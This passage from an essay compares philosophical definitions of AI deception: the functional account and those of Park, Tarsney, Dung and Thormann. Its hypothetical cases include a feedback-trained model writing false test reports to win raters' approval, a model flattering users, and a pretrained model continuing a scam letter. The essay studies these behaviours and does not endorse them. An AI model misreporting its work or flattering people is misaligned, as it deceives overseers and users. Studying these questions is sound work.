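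Zhu and colleagues came closer to studying listeners. They gave a model stories in which a character forms a belief, and trained a probe on the model's internal activity. With the probe, they could identify both what the character believed and whether the belief was true. A model that continues the swindler's letter might likewise represent what the victim believes. This wouldn't overturn the first verdict, because tracking the victim's beliefs would help the model predict what a swindler says next.

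Thormann proposes a more direct test. At the point where the model finishes a deceptive answer, researchers would look for a representation of the listener acquiring a false belief. They would then disrupt that representation and see whether the model became worse at deceiving. Repeating the test on the model from before and after feedback training could help with the fourth case. If the model's false test reports began to depend on such a representation only as raters rewarded them, that would be good evidence that their function is to mislead raters.

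### An accident that costs the same

Suppose the researcher in the first case stores the finished letter with other test material, and a faulty script mails it to a real pensioner, who believes it and loses $4,800. On the functional account, nobody has deceived her. The pensioner might reasonably object that an account of deception with this result leaves out what matters.

Krstić uses a story from the philosopher J. L. Austin to distinguish accidents from mistakes. Two people keep their donkeys in the same field, and one of them sets out to shoot their own. If they shoot the other person's donkey because they think it is theirs, that is a mistake. If they aim at their own donkey but it moves and the bullet hits the other one, that is an accident. The other owner's loss is the same in both cases. On Krstić's view, neither accidents nor mistakes count as deception.

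Thormann quotes a similar concern about AI from the philosopher Christian Tarsney, who says that a system able to persuade people to buy harmful products or support an authoritarian politician is dangerous "regardless of what's going on inside its head". Thormann fully agrees, and a defender of the functional account can too, because Artiga and Paternotte deliberately separate deception from harm. The compliment about the scarf is deceptive even though it harms no one. The accidental letter isn't deceptive, but it is harmful, so a mail filter should stop it whatever its function.

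The function still matters for deciding what to change. If a pretrained model writes false claims because the prompt contains them, removing the prompt should remove that source of false claims. But a feedback-trained model that makes false claims because raters reward them may make them in response to honest questions, and the lab would then have to change how it scores the answers.

The fact that a model's text has no function of misleading doesn't show that the model is less dangerous. Thormann argues that systems capable of deliberate, strategic deception are especially risky because they can adjust what they say to each listener. But a pretrained model might do much the same by continuing the text. Suppose the pensioner writes back that she wants to ask her bank first, and someone adds her reply to the prompt. Swindlers' correspondence contains many answers to that objection, so the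 model may well produce one that suits her. It would be adjusting to her because her reply is now part of the text it is continuing.

### Rival definitions

Other definitions of AI deception classify these cases differently. Park and colleagues (2024), in a survey, define it as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. They don't require the system to have beliefs or goals in any strong sense. Fitting the prompt is an outcome other than the truth, so a pretrained model that regularly continued scam letters for a mailing list might well count as deceptive. But if the same model regularly continued police warnings, it would mostly cause true beliefs. Whether a model systematically causes false beliefs then seems to depend as much on who chooses the prompts as on the model.

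Tarsney's definition applies to statements and doesn't depend on the system's inner workings. A statement is deceptive if it tends to move people's beliefs away from what they would accept with all the relevant information and enough time to think. The letter's claim about a fortune is therefore deceptive even if a faulty script posted it. This is the verdict the pensioner wanted, but the definition also counts honest mistakes as deceptive. In Thormann's example, a model picks up from internet forums the false claim that a seahorse emoji exists. It repeats the claim to a user and links to a forum as its source. The statement is deceptive by Tarsney's definition, even though the model is only passing on an error from its training data.

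Dung (2025), in *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models*, holds that a system is capable of deception only if it can produce false beliefs in others to achieve its own goals. Dung then compares such systems along five dimensions, including how skilful they are at deceiving and how much they know about their situation.

According to Thormann, Dung counts a system as having a goal if saying so helps to explain or predict its behaviour. That makes the swindler's letter difficult to classify. If the model's goal is to predict text, the pensioner's false belief doesn't serve that goal, so the model isn't deceiving her. But the easiest way to predict the next line of the letter may be to assume that its writer wants money. Whether the model is deceiving her then depends on whether getting money is the model's own goal or only that of the character whose letter it is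 continuing.

Thormann's own definition is stricter and relies on belief-like and desire-like states. Together, these states produce behaviour that would bring about what the system "desires" if what it "believes" is true. A thermostat has minimal versions of both, since it measures the temperature and turns on the heating if the room is colder than the target. To deceive strategically, a system must cause another agent to hold a false belief, represent that belief as false, and act from a desire-like state aimed at producing it. It must also represent its behaviour as a way of producing the belief. A thermostat can't do this because it doesn't represent anyone's beliefs.

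These states also depend on history, since Thormann says they exist because of what they did in training or because a designer intended them to do it. A pretrained model may have an internal state that represents the swindler's wish to fool the victim. If training kept that state because it improved the model's predictions, it represents someone else's desire and doesn't function as the model's own.

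The table compares the definitions on the two cases where they differ most.

| Definition | A pretrained model's letter, posted by accident, fools a pensioner | A feedback-trained model's false test report fools a rater |
|---|---|---|
| Functional account | Not deceptive | Deceptive, if misleading raters explains the habit |
| Park and colleagues | Deceptive only if it is part of a regular pattern | Deceptive, if the model does this regularly |
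| Tarsney | Deceptive | Deceptive |
| Dung | Depends on whether the swindler's goals count as the model's | Deceptive, if winning approval counts as the model's goal |
| Thormann | Not strategically deceptive | Strategically deceptive only if the model acts on a representation of what the rater will believe |

The functional account and Thormann's definition therefore agree about the accidental letter but can disagree about the rater. An opossum that plays dead when frightened deceives predators on the functional account, because the behavior survived by misleading them. Thormann doesn't count such a fixed response as strategic deception, and says the same of a model that flatters users only because contradicting them led to bad ratings. A false test report might be a similar reflex. It would then be deceptive in the way the opossum is, even if the model didn't represent the rater's beliefs.
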